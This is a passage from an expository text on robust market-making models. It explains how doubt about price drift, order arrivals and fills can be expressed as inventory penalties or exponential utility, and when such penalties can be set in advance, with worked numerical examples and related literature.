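whenever this is positive, and the buying quote has $h_{q+1}$ in place of $h_{q-1}$. If she holds too many shares, $h_{q-1}$ is larger than $h_q$, so she accepts a lower price to be rid of one.

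### From doubt to penalty

Suppose she trusts everything in this model except $\alpha$. The opponent may replace it with another drift $\eta$, at a cost of $(\alpha-\eta)^2/(2\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2)$ per second. The weight $\varphi_\alpha$ is $1/\theta$ in the earlier notation, so a high $\varphi_\alpha$ means much doubt. Since the slope of her value in $S$ is $q$, the opponent solves

$$\min_\eta \; \eta q + \frac{(\alpha-\eta)^2}{2\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2}.$$

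Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst drift, $\eta^* = \alpha - \varphi_\alpha\sigma^2 q$. Putting it back leaves $\alpha q - \tfrac12\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q^2$. The opponent's choice does not depend on her quotes, so the order of moves makes no difference. Her Bellman equation becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\partial_t h_q + \alpha q - \tfrac12\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q^2 &+ \max_{\delta^+} \lambda e^{-\kappa\delta^+}\left(\delta^+ + h_{q-1} - h_q\right) \\ &+ \max_{\delta^-} \lambda e^{-\kappa\delta^-}\left(\delta^- + h_{q+1} - h_q\right) = 0.\end{aligned}$$

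A second trader has no doubts, but her firm charges her for inventory. She maximises

$$E\left[\text{final wealth} - \phi\sigma^2\int_t^T q_s^2\, ds\right].$$

Her Bellman equation is the same except that $\phi\sigma^2q^2$ replaces $\tfrac12\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q^2$. If $\phi = \varphi_\alpha/2$, the two equations and their conditions at time $T$ are identical, and Cartea and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution. The two traders therefore have the same value function and post the same quotes at every time and every inventory.

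The paper's main numerical example has $\sigma = 0.01$, so the price typically moves by about a cent in a second, and $\varphi_\alpha = 20$. With no drift in the reference model, a trader who holds three shares plans for a drift of $-20 \times 0.01^2 \times 3 = -0.006$, a fall of 0.6 cents a second, which would cost her 1.8 cents a second. The opponent's payment offsets half of that, leaving a deduction of 0.9 cents a second. The second trader's firm could get the same quotes by announcing a fixed tariff of 0.1 cents a second for a position of one share, 0.4 for two and 0.9 for three.

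Cartea and Jaimungal had already put a running penalty on inventory into a market-making model, as had Guilbaud and Pham, to let a trader give up some expected profit for less risk. The 2017 paper calls the earlier introduction of the penalty "ad hoc" and offers doubt about drift as a reason for it. *High-frequency market-making for multi-dimensional Markov processes* (2013) attributes a similar penalty to the trader's own aversion to inventory risk. The trader in that model, like the one who doubts the drift, adjusts her quotes to attract orders that shrink her position.

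If the penalty stands for doubt, the error-rate test from the earlier coin example can show how much doubt is reasonable. Suppose a trader holds three shares while an observer tries to decide from the price whether the drift is zero or −0.6 cents a second. The observer would be wrong about 17% of the time after ten seconds and 1% of the time after a minute. A weight of 20 is therefore defensible if large positions last only seconds, but hard to defend if the trader holds them for minutes.

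### A fear that follows the position

A falling price hurts someone who owns shares, while a rising price hurts someone who owes them. So the opponent pushes the price down when $q$ is positive, up when $q$ is negative and not at all when $q$ is zero. The trader plans for a falling market until she has sold her last share, and if she sells one more she plans for a rising one, even though she has learned nothing new about the market.

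When the reference model has a nonzero drift, the feared drift changes sign at a nonzero inventory. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 cents a second and $\varphi_\alpha$ is still 20. A trader with one share plans for a rise of 0.2 cents a second, a trader with two plans for no drift, and a trader with three plans for a fall. Ignoring the profits from quoting, a trader would also most like to hold two shares, since $\alpha q - \tfrac12\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q^2$ is largest there.

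The trader does not actually expect the worst drift. If she expected the price to drift by $-\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q$, where $q$ is her current inventory, she would deduct the full $\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2q^2$. At three shares, that would be 1.8 cents a second instead of the 0.9 she does deduct.

The table shows how doubt about the drift changes the selling quote ten seconds before the session ends. It uses the paper's closed-form solution with $\kappa = 15$, two orders a second on each side, an inventory limit of three shares and a liquidation cost of $0.01q$ per share. The buying quotes are the mirror image.

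| Inventory | Feared drift (cents a second) | Penalty (cents a second) | Selling quote without doubt (cents above midprice) | Selling quote with $\varphi_\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 11.3 |

A trader who doubts the drift sells at a lower price when she is long and asks a higher price when she is short, so her inventory returns to zero faster. Cartea and colleagues prove that more doubt about drift always moves the quotes in these directions when the two sides of the market are symmetric. The quotes also move slightly at zero inventory, where there is neither a penalty nor a feared drift, because the next trade will create a position. The gap between her two quotes then widens from 14.4 to 14.7 cents, which the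 paper describes as a buffer against traders who know more than she does.

Because of the inventory limit, this problem has no breakdown point, and the value stays finite for every finite $\varphi_\alpha$.

### Plans on which the two traders disagree

The equivalence is strong because the value functions and quotes are equal, but the two objectives do not rank every plan the same way. Suppose both traders own one share, $\varphi_\alpha$ is 20 and the reference model has no drift. Under both of the plans compared here, the trader keeps the share for one second. Under one plan, she then keeps it for another second only if the price has risen, and under the other, only if it has fallen. Neither plan earns anything on average.

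The penalised trader pays 0.1 cents for each second she holds the share. She expects to hold it for a second and a half whether she plans to keep it for an extra second after a rise or after a fall, so both plans cost her 0.15 cents. The doubting trader values the first plan at −0.142 cents and the second at −0.158 cents. Her worst case is a falling price, which makes a rise less likely, so she is less likely to hold the share for the extra second under the first plan.

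This disagreement never shows in the traders' quotes, because the best policy in the model depends on time and inventory but not on past price moves, and the two objectives give the same value for any such policy. An observer could see it only by offering the traders a choice between inferior plans.

### Doubt about orders and fills

The ordinary entropy penalty uses one weight for the whole model, so a trader who doubts the drift must doubt everything else to the same degree. But she may have good reason to doubt the drift more than the arrival rate of orders, because drift is hard to estimate, whereas she can count thousands of arriving orders in a day. Cartea and colleagues therefore use separate weights for drift ($\varphi_\alpha$), the arrival rate ($\varphi_\lambda$) and the probability that an arriving order fills her quote ($\varphi_\kappa$). A weight of zero leaves that part of the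 model unchanged.

They build an alternative model in steps, changing one part at a time, and penalise the log likelihood ratio of each step with its own weight. The penalties add up to ordinary relative entropy when the weights are equal but not when they differ, because each step compares two intermediate models while the expectation is taken under the final one. If the parts were changed in an arbitrary order, the expected penalty could even be negative. They avoid this by first changing whichever of the arrival rate and fill probability has the larger weight.

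Doubt about arrivals makes the trader plan for fewer orders. If $G$ is what she expects to gain from an arriving order at her chosen quote, the gain per second from that side falls from $\lambda G$ to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varphi_\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\varphi_\lambda G}\right).$$

With $\varphi_\lambda = 6$ and the other parameters as in the table, she plans for about 1.75 orders a second on each side, instead of 2, when she has no inventory. When she is long three shares and wants to sell, she plans for only about 1.5 buyers a second. As with doubt about drift, she returns to zero inventory faster and widens her quotes. But $G$ depends on her value function, so the firm could not announce a schedule for this deduction before solving the problem.

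Doubt about fills has the opposite effect. She fears that orders will not reach her quotes, so she moves the quotes closer to the midprice. The basic distance falls from $1/\kappa$ to $\log(1+\varphi_\kappa/\kappa)/\varphi_\kappa$, or from 6.7 cents to 6.1 when $\varphi_\kappa$ is 3 and to 4.6 when it is 15. She trades more often and earns less per trade, which leaves her more exposed to better-informed traders.

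A trader with all three doubts can quote nearer to the midprice than the confident trader or further from it. With weights of 20 for drift, 10 for arrivals and 1 for fills, some of her selling quotes start further from the midprice than the confident trader's and become nearer as the session ends. With weights of 10, 1 and 2, her selling quotes are always nearer. Ordinary risk aversion is less flexible, because in the standard model with exponential utility, raising it can move a quote in only one direction at a given time and inventory.

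### Equal doubts give exponential utility

Let all three weights equal $\varphi$, and let $W_T$ be final wealth after unwinding. The opponent now pays ordinary relative entropy at a price of $1/\varphi$, so by the exponential duality the value of a plan is

$$-\frac{1}{\varphi}\log E_P\!\left[e^{-\varphi W_T}\right].$$

This is the certainty equivalent of a trader with exponential utility and constant risk aversion $\varphi$. She trusts her model, has no running penalty and dislikes all variation in her final wealth, whether it comes from the price or from chance in which quotes fill.

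The paper's general equation confirms this. With equal weights, the gain from selling becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\, e^{-\kappa\delta^+}\left(1 - e^{-\varphi(\delta^+ + h_{q-1} - h_q)}\right),$$

with a matching term for buying, and the inventory term is still $-\tfrac12\varphi\sigma^2q^2$. This is exactly the Bellman equation for exponential utility. The abstract claims only that the ambiguity-averse and risk-averse market makers "coincide in a limiting case", but equal weights produce the match at any positive level of doubt.

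So the drift-only trader and the exponential-utility trader can have identical inventory terms and still quote differently. With a weight of 20, the basic distance from the midprice is 6.7 cents for the first and 4.2 cents for the second. The first treats the randomness of fills as ordinary risk and averages over it, while the second reduces it by quoting closer to the midprice and earning less per fill.

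### An objection to the penalty as an objective

Feys (2026), in *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework*, uses axioms to argue that exponential utility is the only one of these objectives that a consistent market maker can hold. The two traditions in the title are exponential utility over final wealth, which Avellaneda and Stoikov made standard, and the running penalty. Feys names Guéant (2017), which unified the equations of the two traditions, as the closest precedent.

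There are five axioms. A sure dollar must add a dollar of value, and a strategy that ends with nothing must be worth nothing. Preferences must be concave, so that mixing strategies never hurts. Earlier preferences must not foreseeably conflict with later ones. Two strategies with the same probability distribution of final wealth must have the same value, a condition called law-invariance. Feys proves that these axioms leave only the exponential certainty equivalent, with one free parameter $\gamma$ for risk aversion. The running penalty then remains valid as an approximation for small inventories, with a coefficient of $\gamma\sigma^2/2$ on $q^2$.

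That coefficient is the same as the one from drift doubt, with $\gamma$ in place of $\varphi_\alpha$. A desk that charges 0.1 cents a second on a single share, at a volatility of one cent, has an implied $\gamma$ of 20 on Feys's account and an implied $\varphi_\alpha$ of 20 under drift doubt.

Law-invariance is the axiom that rules out a trader who doubts only the drift. If she is offered two gambles with identical odds under her reference model, one on the price and one on the number of arriving orders, she values the gamble on the price less because the opponent can tamper with it. This violates law-invariance and follows Ellsberg's pattern, with the price as the unfamiliar urn. Someone who finds the urn choices reasonable will not accept the axiom, and without it the theorem doesn't require the trader to have exponential utility. Feys presents the result as conditional on the axioms and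 allows that a practitioner may have good reasons to work outside them.

Feys also proposes that trading desks check their models by computing $\gamma$ once from the inventory penalty and once from the quoted spreads, and treat a lasting difference between the two values as a sign of poor calibration or a violated axiom. A trader who doubts only the drift would fail this check without any calibration error, because her inventory penalty would imply a $\gamma$ of 20 and the basic distance of her quotes a $\gamma$ of zero.

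### Related results in other trading problems

In later trading models, doubt still makes traders more cautious, but it often acts like risk aversion instead of a fixed inventory penalty. *Portfolio liquidation under factor uncertainty* (Horst, Xia and Zhou, 2019) studies a trader who must sell a large position and is unsure how much her own selling moves the price. There, aversion to this ambiguity is observationally equivalent to greater risk aversion, which suggests that it makes her sell faster.

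*Robust Trading for Ambiguity-averse Insiders* studies an insider who has private information about an asset but doesn't know what the rest of the market believes. She picks the order that does best under the most damaging beliefs. Her strategy is the same as that of an insider who has no such doubt but has risk-sensitive recursive preferences, which apply an exponential average one period at a time.

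With several assets, the feared drift need not change sign during a session. *Trading Foreign Exchange Triplets* (2020) simulates an ambiguity-averse broker who trades currency pairs and adjusts each pair's drift. For the New Zealand dollar against the Australian dollar, the average adjustment stays negative throughout the session, and the broker keeps selling. The cost of holding a position at the close barely affects these adjustments at the start of the session.

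### A test on simulated markets

Cartea and colleagues also tested whether doubt about the model improves a trader's results. They simulated a market more complicated than the trader's reference model. The simulation draws in part on *Algorithmic Trading, Stochastic Control, and Mutually-Exciting Processes* by Cartea, Jaimungal and Ricci, in which the trader's model lets orders trigger further orders and briefly shift the price's drift. In the simulation, each market order to buy raises the drift by 0.1 cents a second, an effect that fades over about a second. The order also makes further orders more likely for a short time, especially orders to buy. Sell orders lower the drift instead. So a market maker who has just sold a share tends to see the price rise.

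The trader knows none of this, and her reference model assumes constant order rates, constant fill probabilities and no drift, all set to their correct long-run averages. For each combination of doubt weights, the authors ran 30,000 sessions of 300 seconds, with an inventory limit of eight shares. They varied the weight on drift separately and kept the other two weights equal to each other.

Doubt about drift reduced the standard deviation of profits and considerably raised the Sharpe ratio, here the mean profit divided by its standard deviation. Over some ranges, doubt about arrivals and fills raised the mean profit and left the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged. The plotted mean profits all lie between 6.5 and 6.8 dollars a session, while the standard deviations range from about 0.8 to 1.05, so the Sharpe ratio improved mostly because profits were steadier. Sampling error is small, since with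 30,000 sessions the standard error of a mean is about half a cent.

The amount of doubt behind these gains is less clear. The caption gives a range of 0 to 10 for the drift weight, but the labels on the curves run only from 0 to 2. A weight of 2 is modest. At three shares it corresponds to a feared drift of 0.06 cents a second, and an observer who watched the price for the full 300 seconds at that position would still confuse the feared drift with the reference drift about 30% of the time.

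The authors chose both the true market and the ways in which the trader's model was wrong. Her model had the right averages but left out a short-lived drift that moved against her after each trade, a setting where smaller inventories should help. In real markets a model can be wrong in other ways, for instance if the averages change. The test also cannot show that doubt about drift works better than a penalty, because in the runs where drift was the only doubt, a trader with full confidence in the same reference model and a penalty of half the weight would have posted the same quotes and earned the same profits.

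## When the penalty can be written down in advance

The market maker's firm can announce its inventory penalty before the session opens because a one-dollar fall in the price always costs her a dollar for each share she holds. Few agents who doubt their models have an exposure this easy to determine.

### The slope condition

When the state moves continuously, the opponent's best reply leaves the deduction

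$$D(c,x) = \frac{1}{2\theta}\left|\sigma_d(c,x)^\top V_x(x)\right|^2,$$

where $\sigma_d$ includes only the sources of noise whose drift the agent doubts. Everything in this formula is available in advance except $V_x$, the slope of the value function. If $\sigma_d^\top V_x$ equals a known function $g(c,x)$ of the state and action, we can write down the penalty $|g|^2/(2\theta)$ without solving the problem. For the market maker, $g$ is $\sigma q$.

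Such a penalty stays correct when the rest of the environment changes. With the earlier parameters, a trader holding three shares deducts 0.9 cents a second whether orders arrive twice a second or twenty times. If the volatility changes, the firm can recalculate the penalty with the formula it already has.

The known function can also depend on the action. Suppose an investor maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth $W$ and puts a fraction $\pi$ of it in a stock with volatility $s$. Her value is $\log W$ plus a term that does not depend on wealth, so its slope is $1/W$. A shock to the stock changes her wealth in proportion to $\pi s W$. Multiplying this by the slope gives $\pi s$, so the penalty is $\pi^2s^2/(2\theta)$, which transfers. With most other power utility functions, the slope contains a factor that depends on her future investment opportunities, and the penalty transfers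 only if $\theta$ is scaled by the value to cancel that factor.

Small changes to the market maker's problem also break the condition. If the price tends to return to a long-run level, a one-dollar rise today is worth less than a dollar per share to a market maker who will hold the shares for a while. How much less depends on how quickly she will sell, which is part of the solution.

A penalty carried over from one setting to another may not have the same effect. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trading algorithm with and without a fixed inventory penalty. In one simulated market, the penalty cut the standard deviation of normalised cash flow from 8.20 to 2.81 when the capacity was 2 lots, but only from 2.39 to 1.41 when it was 20. The paper concludes that a fixed penalty does not control inventory effectively where trading rates depend on the state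 of the market.

### A penalty that does not transfer

Even when the slope condition fails, some running penalty reproduces the robust agent's behaviour in her present environment. Solving the robust problem and holding the resulting $V_x$ fixed makes the deduction $D(c,x)$ a known function of $c$ and $x$, which can serve as the penalty. An agent who trusts the reference model and maximises the expected discounted total of $U - D$ then behaves as the robust agent does.

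To prove that the two agents match, let this second agent follow any policy. Because $V$ solves the robust Bellman equation,

$$\mu\cdot V_x + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma^\top V_{xx}\sigma) - \delta V \;\le\; -(U - D),$$

with equality when she follows the robust policy. The left side, multiplied by $e^{-\delta t}$, is the expected rate of change of $e^{-\delta t}V(x_t)$. Adding up over time gives

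$$V(x_0) \;\ge\; E\int_0^T e^{-\delta t}(U - D)\,dt + e^{-\delta T}E[V(x_T)],$$

again with equality for the robust policy. If the last term vanishes as $T$ grows, no policy earns more than $V(x_0)$ and the robust policy earns exactly that. The two agents therefore have the same value and an optimal policy in common. The argument needs $V$ to be smooth enough for these derivatives to make sense, and the random terms to average zero.

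If the agent's action affects the volatility, the charge has to vary with the action. Suppose the firm charged the log investor a fixed sum, equal to the deduction at her robust choice of $\pi$. She would pay the same whatever she did, so she would buy as much stock as an investor with no doubts about the model.

This penalty comes out of the solution, so it can change whenever the environment does. Suppose an engineer keeps an antenna pointed at a satellite. The pointing error $x$ wanders randomly with a variance of 1 per second, and she corrects it at speed $c$. Her cost per second is $x^2 + rc^2$, and she minimises its long-run average. She doubts the drift of the error, with theta equal to 4. Her value function is quadratic with coefficient $P$, and the robust equation gives

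$$\frac{1}{P^2} = \frac1r - \frac{2}{\theta}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{2P^2}{\theta}\,x^2, \qquad \text{correction speed} = \frac{P}{r}\,|x|.$$

With $r = 1$, the penalty is exactly $x^2$. An engineer with no doubts and a cost of $2x^2 + c^2$ would have the same average cost and make the same corrections, at a speed of 1.41 times the error.

Now suppose the weight on corrections rises to $r = 1.5$. The second engineer, who still penalises error by $2x^2$, slows the rate of correction to 1.15 times the error. The doubting engineer raises her rate to 1.63 times the error, because she fears that an error left alone will grow. Matching her now takes a penalty of $4x^2$. An observer who carried over the penalty from the first environment would wrongly predict that she slows down.

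### A drift somewhere within a band

Suppose the market maker knows only that the price drift lies within $k$ of $\alpha$ and may move around freely inside that band. The opponent pays nothing to stay in the band and cannot leave it, so it chooses whichever end hurts her:

$$\min_{|\eta-\alpha|\le k} \eta q = \alpha q - k|q|.$$

A trader with no doubts whose firm charges $k|q|$ has the same Bellman equation. Value and policy both match, and the penalty transfers.

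To compare this with the quadratic penalty, let $k$ be 0.3 cents a second, so that both penalties are 0.9 cents at three shares. At one share, the band's penalty is 0.3 cents and the quadratic penalty is 0.1. Because the band penalises the first share more, it has a larger effect on her quotes when she has no inventory. With the earlier parameters and ten seconds to go, the gap between her buying and selling quotes at zero inventory is 14.9 cents with the band, 14.7 with the quadratic penalty and 14.4 when she has no doubt about the model.

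The penalty has a kink at zero, so holding nothing can be best. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 cents a second, a trader with the band expects to lose on any position, long or short, because the drift might be against her. The quadratic penalty is flat at zero, so a small enough position always seems worth holding when there is some drift to exploit. Ignoring profits from quoting, a trader with the quadratic penalty would hold one share.

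Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, finds the point at which an investor who considers every model within a relative-entropy budget stops holding stock. In the standard Black–Scholes model of stock prices with an uncertain drift, she takes the same position as if she considered every drift in a band around the estimate. If the band covers $z$ standard errors around the estimated average return, she holds stock only when that estimate is more than $z$ standard errors above the risk-free return. A century of US data passes this test for a 95% confidence interval. With the same ratio of return to risk but 18.66 years of data or less, she would hold none.

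The formula $k|q|$ assumes the drift can change during the session. Suppose instead that the trader knows the drift is constant and lies within $k$ of zero. The opponent must pick one drift for the whole session, so the harm it can do depends on her average inventory. If she starts with no shares and the two sides of the market are symmetric, her ordinary quotes produce an average inventory of zero. No constant drift then lowers her expected profit, so she quotes as if she had no doubts. In this case, the penalty $k|q|$ gives the wrong value and the wrong quotes.

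The trader may change her mind later, because if she reconsiders while holding three shares, she will fear a falling price. Letting the drift vary freely prevents this by making the set of models rectangular. But Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that enlarging a set of models for this purpose can produce a worst case that the agent never considered possible. Here, that worst case would be a drift that reverses whenever her position changes sign.

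### Jumps, orders and fills

Slopes are not enough when the state jumps. Suppose an event arrives at rate $\lambda$ and changes the agent's value by $\Delta$. The opponent can multiply the rate by $z$, which uses $\lambda(z\log z - z + 1)$ of relative entropy per second. Its best choice is $z = e^{-\Delta/\theta}$, and the deduction is

$$\lambda\left[\Delta - \theta\left(1 - e^{-\Delta/\theta}\right)\right].$$

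So the condition for a transferable penalty is now that $\Delta$ be known in advance.

Prices that jump can also meet the condition. Suppose the price moves only in five-cent jumps, about one every 50 seconds in each direction, which gives the same variance per second as before. Each jump changes the market maker's value by five cents for every share she holds or owes, so the firm can still announce a penalty in advance, and the penalised problem has the same value and policy as the robust one. With theta at 0.05, which corresponds to a doubt weight of 20, the penalty is 0.11 cents a second for one share and 1.8 cents a second for three. The three-share penalty is twice what it is with continuous prices. When she holds three shares, the opponent raises the frequency of falls to about one every two and a half seconds.

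Customer orders do not satisfy the condition, because what a filled order is worth to the market maker depends on her value function. Suppose she doubts only the arrival rate, with a weight of 6, and the session has a long time to run. When she holds three shares, the deduction for buyers who might not come is 1.3 cents a second if her inventory limit is three shares, but 0.4 cents a second if it is eight. The penalty for doubt about the drift is the same under both limits.

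Doubt about fills causes the same difficulty, because the harm from a missed fill also depends on what the trade would have been worth. For both kinds of doubt, the firm can solve the robust problem first and then charge the trader according to her inventory, her quotes and the time. This charge gives her the same value and policy as the robust problem, but it does not transfer to other problems.

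The environment also affects whether uncertainty about the drift or the jump rate matters more. *Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty* (2026) measures how much worse a policy that ignores uncertainty performs in the worst case than the robust policy. In its example, this loss was more sensitive to uncertainty about the jump rate than about the drift when the baseline drift was 2, and the reverse was true when it was −2.

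### A different volatility

Under relative entropy, the opponent cannot change the volatility of a continuously moving price. Suppose an observer is trying to distinguish the reference volatility from one that is 10% higher. Each price change she records adds about 0.0097 of relative entropy, however short the interval between records, so recording a thousand times a second adds 9.7 every second. With a continuous record, the total is infinite after any length of time, and the two models are mutually singular, meaning that each gives zero probability to the price paths the other produces. A drift of 0.6 cents a second, by contrast, adds 0.18 every second at any recording frequency.

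For this reason, the penalty formulation in *Lifetime Ruin under High-watermark Fees and Drift Uncertainty* (2019) covers only uncertainty about drift. *Sensitivity of robust optimization problems under drift and volatility uncertainty* (2023) instead lets both drift and volatility vary within an explicit set around their reference values, and approximates the effect on value when the set is small.

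Suppose the opponent may choose any volatility $s$ between two limits. Volatility affects the agent only through the term $\tfrac12 s^2V_{SS}$, where $V_{SS}$ is the second derivative of the agent's value with respect to the price. The risk-neutral market maker's value is linear in the price, so this term is zero. If she is uncertain only about volatility, she has the same value and policy as a trader with no uncertainty and no penalty.

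Volatility does matter to her if she also doubts the drift. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, it affects the quotes only in combination with that doubt. Higher volatility makes a false drift harder to detect, which lets the opponent distort the drift more, so she plans for the upper limit on volatility. If that limit is 1.2 cents instead of 1, the penalty at three shares rises from 0.9 to 1.3 cents a second. The penalty still transfers, provided she sets the limit beforehand.

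When value is curved in the price, the penalty can be written down in advance only if the curvature is already known. Suppose a risk-neutral bank has sold a contract that pays the square of the final price, and the bank cannot trade before the contract pays out. In the driftless reference model, the curvature of the bank's value is −2 at every price, so doubt about volatility costs it $s_{\max}^2 - \sigma^2$ per unit of time. If the bank can also choose hedges whose payoffs are curved in the price, the curvature depends on its future choices, and it has to solve the problem before it can write down the penalty.

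### Other ways to charge the opponent

Relative entropy makes the opponent's cost of a drift $\sigma h$ proportional to $h^2$, but this is only one possibility. Faidi, Matoussi and Mnif (2013), in *Optimal stochastic control problem under model uncertainty with non-entropy penalty*, allow any convex cost per unit of time, here written $\psi(h)$. Applied to the market maker, the opponent's problem gives the inventory penalty

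$$\max_h\; -\sigma h q - \psi(h).$$

A quadratic cost gives a quadratic penalty. A cost that is zero for $|h|$ up to $k$ and infinite beyond it gives the penalty $k|q|$. If the cost rises with the fourth power of $h$, the penalty rises with $|q|^{4/3}$, an exponent between those of the other two. In each case, the penalty transfers, and the penalised problem has the same value and policy as the robust one.

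Conversely, any convex penalty that is zero at zero inventory and treats long and short positions alike corresponds to some cost $\psi$. The formula cannot produce a penalty that isn't convex, because for each $h$ it gives a straight line in $q$, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. For example, a flat fee on every open position is not convex, so doubt about drift alone cannot reproduce it.

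In the other class in Faidi and colleagues' paper, the opponent's cost is a convex function of the likelihood ratio between the alternative and the reference model. This class includes relative entropy and the chi-square divergence, which averages the squared distance of the likelihood ratio from one. The table compares the penalties from applying half the chi-square divergence to the price jumps moment by moment with the other penalties. The drift band and the fourth-power cost are scaled to give 0.90 at three shares.

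| What the trader doubts | Opponent's cost | Penalty at 1 share (cents a second) | At 2 shares | At 3 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Relative entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Drift | Free within a band | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Drift | Fourth power | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Rate of price jumps | Relative entropy | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.81 |
| Rate of price jumps | Half of chi-square | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

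For a continuously moving price, half of chi-square applied at each instant would give the same penalty as relative entropy, because smooth divergences are all approximately quadratic for very small changes in probability. *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility* (Skiadas, 2013) generalises this result. With Brownian noise, an agent who uses a smooth divergence has the same form of continuous-time preferences as one with ordinary risk aversion. With jumps, this holds only for relative entropy.

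The result also depends on whether the opponent is penalised moment by moment or once for the whole session. If the opponent is penalised once, using half the chi-square divergence, the trader maximises her mean final wealth minus its variance divided by $2\theta$, as long as this requires no negative probabilities. Her best quotes then depend on how much she has already earned, because a gain now can offset or add to the spread of final outcomes. A penalty that depends only on inventory and time ignores past earnings, so it matches neither her value nor her policy.

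Other measures of distance usually require numerical solutions. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a Sinkhorn distance, which depends on how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. Their market maker already has a quadratic inventory penalty, and they add doubt about how the whole market will evolve, including order flow and liquidity. The value of a change in liquidity is not known in advance, so this doubt does not reduce to a second inventory penalty. They found that robustness improved performance in liquid markets but could reduce profits in illiquid ones, where cautious quotes missed scarce trades.

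### Doubt that shrinks and doubt that lasts

With a fixed theta, the market maker doubts the drift as much after an hour of trading as she did at the start, and her inventory penalty stays the same. If she learns from prices, the slope condition fails, because a fall in the price then lowers her estimate of the drift as well as the value of her shares. Gradually lowering the penalty's coefficient is therefore not enough to account for learning.

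Suppose she thinks the drift is constant, and ten seconds of prices reduce the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it from 0.6 to 0.28 cents a second. She uses her updated estimate as the reference model but still doubts it, with the usual weight of 20. If she holds three shares and expects to keep them for five more seconds, a price fall also lowers her estimate of the drift, so it hurts her about as much as if she held 4.2 shares. Her deduction is then about 1.7 cents a second instead of 0.9. Because the deduction depends on how long she expects to hold the shares, the original penalty doesn't carry over to this case. Solving her problem first gives a penalty on inventory, estimate and time that matches her value and policy.

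The slope problem disappears when each decision stands alone. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, study an investor who chooses a position $U_t$ each period and has exponential utility with risk aversion $\lambda$ over that period's gain. She averages over the possible drifts instead of planning for the worst. If her estimate of the drift is $m_t$ with variance $v_t$, and returns have variance $\sigma^2$ around the drift, her best position maximises

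$$m_tU_t - \tfrac12\lambda\sigma^2U_t^2 - \tfrac12\lambda v_tU_t^2.$$

The last term is a running penalty on the position. An investor who was certain that the drift was $m_t$ and faced this penalty would choose the same positions and have the same expected utility. With normal distributions, $v_t$ does not depend on the returns she observes, so the whole schedule of penalties is known in advance.

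The schedule depends on whether she thinks the drift can change. If the drift is constant and $v_0$ is a twentieth of $\sigma^2$, the penalty halves after 20 periods and falls to a tenth after 180. If the drift keeps changing, new uncertainty can offset what she learns, and the penalty stays level. Mueller and colleagues call this second case stationary ambiguity and use it to design simulators for training trading policies, because the common practice of drawing a parameter once per simulated path trains a policy to act more confidently as time passes.

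In one test of the two investors, the drift started high and abruptly turned negative. The investor who assumed a constant drift took larger positions and did better at first. After the switch she was slow to cut them, because her estimate still reflected the earlier returns. Over the whole period, her average utility was much lower than that of the investor whose doubt had lasted.

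## Doubt that looks like risk aversion or patience

A running penalty is only one way to describe a doubting agent. Economists more often explain cautious behaviour by risk aversion or by how heavily the agent discounts the future. In some standard models, doubt has exactly the same effect as a change in risk aversion or in the discount rate.

### A cost for every alternative model

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) proposed a general form, called variational preferences, that includes most of the preferences discussed so far. The agent scores an option $f$ by

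$$V(f) = \min_p \int u(f)\,dp + c(p),$$

where $c(p)$ is the opponent's cost of using the model $p$. The cost function must be convex and equal zero for at least one model, and it must meet a technical continuity condition. If the cost is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the agent is of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin type. If it is theta times relative entropy, she has multiplier preferences.

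Maccheroni and colleagues arrived at this form by weakening Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom. The weaker version requires only that, when we mix each of two options with the same sure payoff in a given proportion, the choice of sure payoff doesn't change how we rank the mixtures. The multiplier trader who refused to risk $1 to win $1.10, but accepted a tenth of that bet, violates the original axiom and satisfies the weaker one.

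Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, distinguishes a multiplier agent from the rest of this broad class. If two bets pay the same amount whenever some event fails to occur, the principle requires that changing that amount not change the agent's preference between them.

Relative entropy follows from these axioms in combination, although it appears in none of them. Roughly, the sure-thing principle makes the agent's score a sum over states, so she maximises $\int \varphi(u(f))\,dq$ for some function $\varphi$ and some probability $q$. The weaker independence axiom implies that adding the same utility to both options in every state can't reverse her preference. Only linear and exponential functions $\varphi$ have this property, and uncertainty aversion rules out the convex exponentials. That leaves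 linear $\varphi$, which gives ordinary expected utility, and $\varphi(u) = -e^{-u/\theta}$, which the exponential duality turns into the multiplier form.

An agent who obeys Savage's sure-thing principle can still produce Ellsberg's pattern, because Strzalecki treats a draw from the known urn as an objective lottery, with odds that the agent accepts, and a draw from the unknown urn as a subjective bet. The principle restricts her choices among subjective bets but does not require her to treat a lottery the same way.

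Another of Ellsberg's examples is harder to accommodate. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize added for yellow, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle if the states are the three colours. A multiplier agent can make these choices only if the states are the possible contents of the urn and the draw itself is an objective lottery. Red then wins a third of the time in every state, so the opponent can't change that probability.

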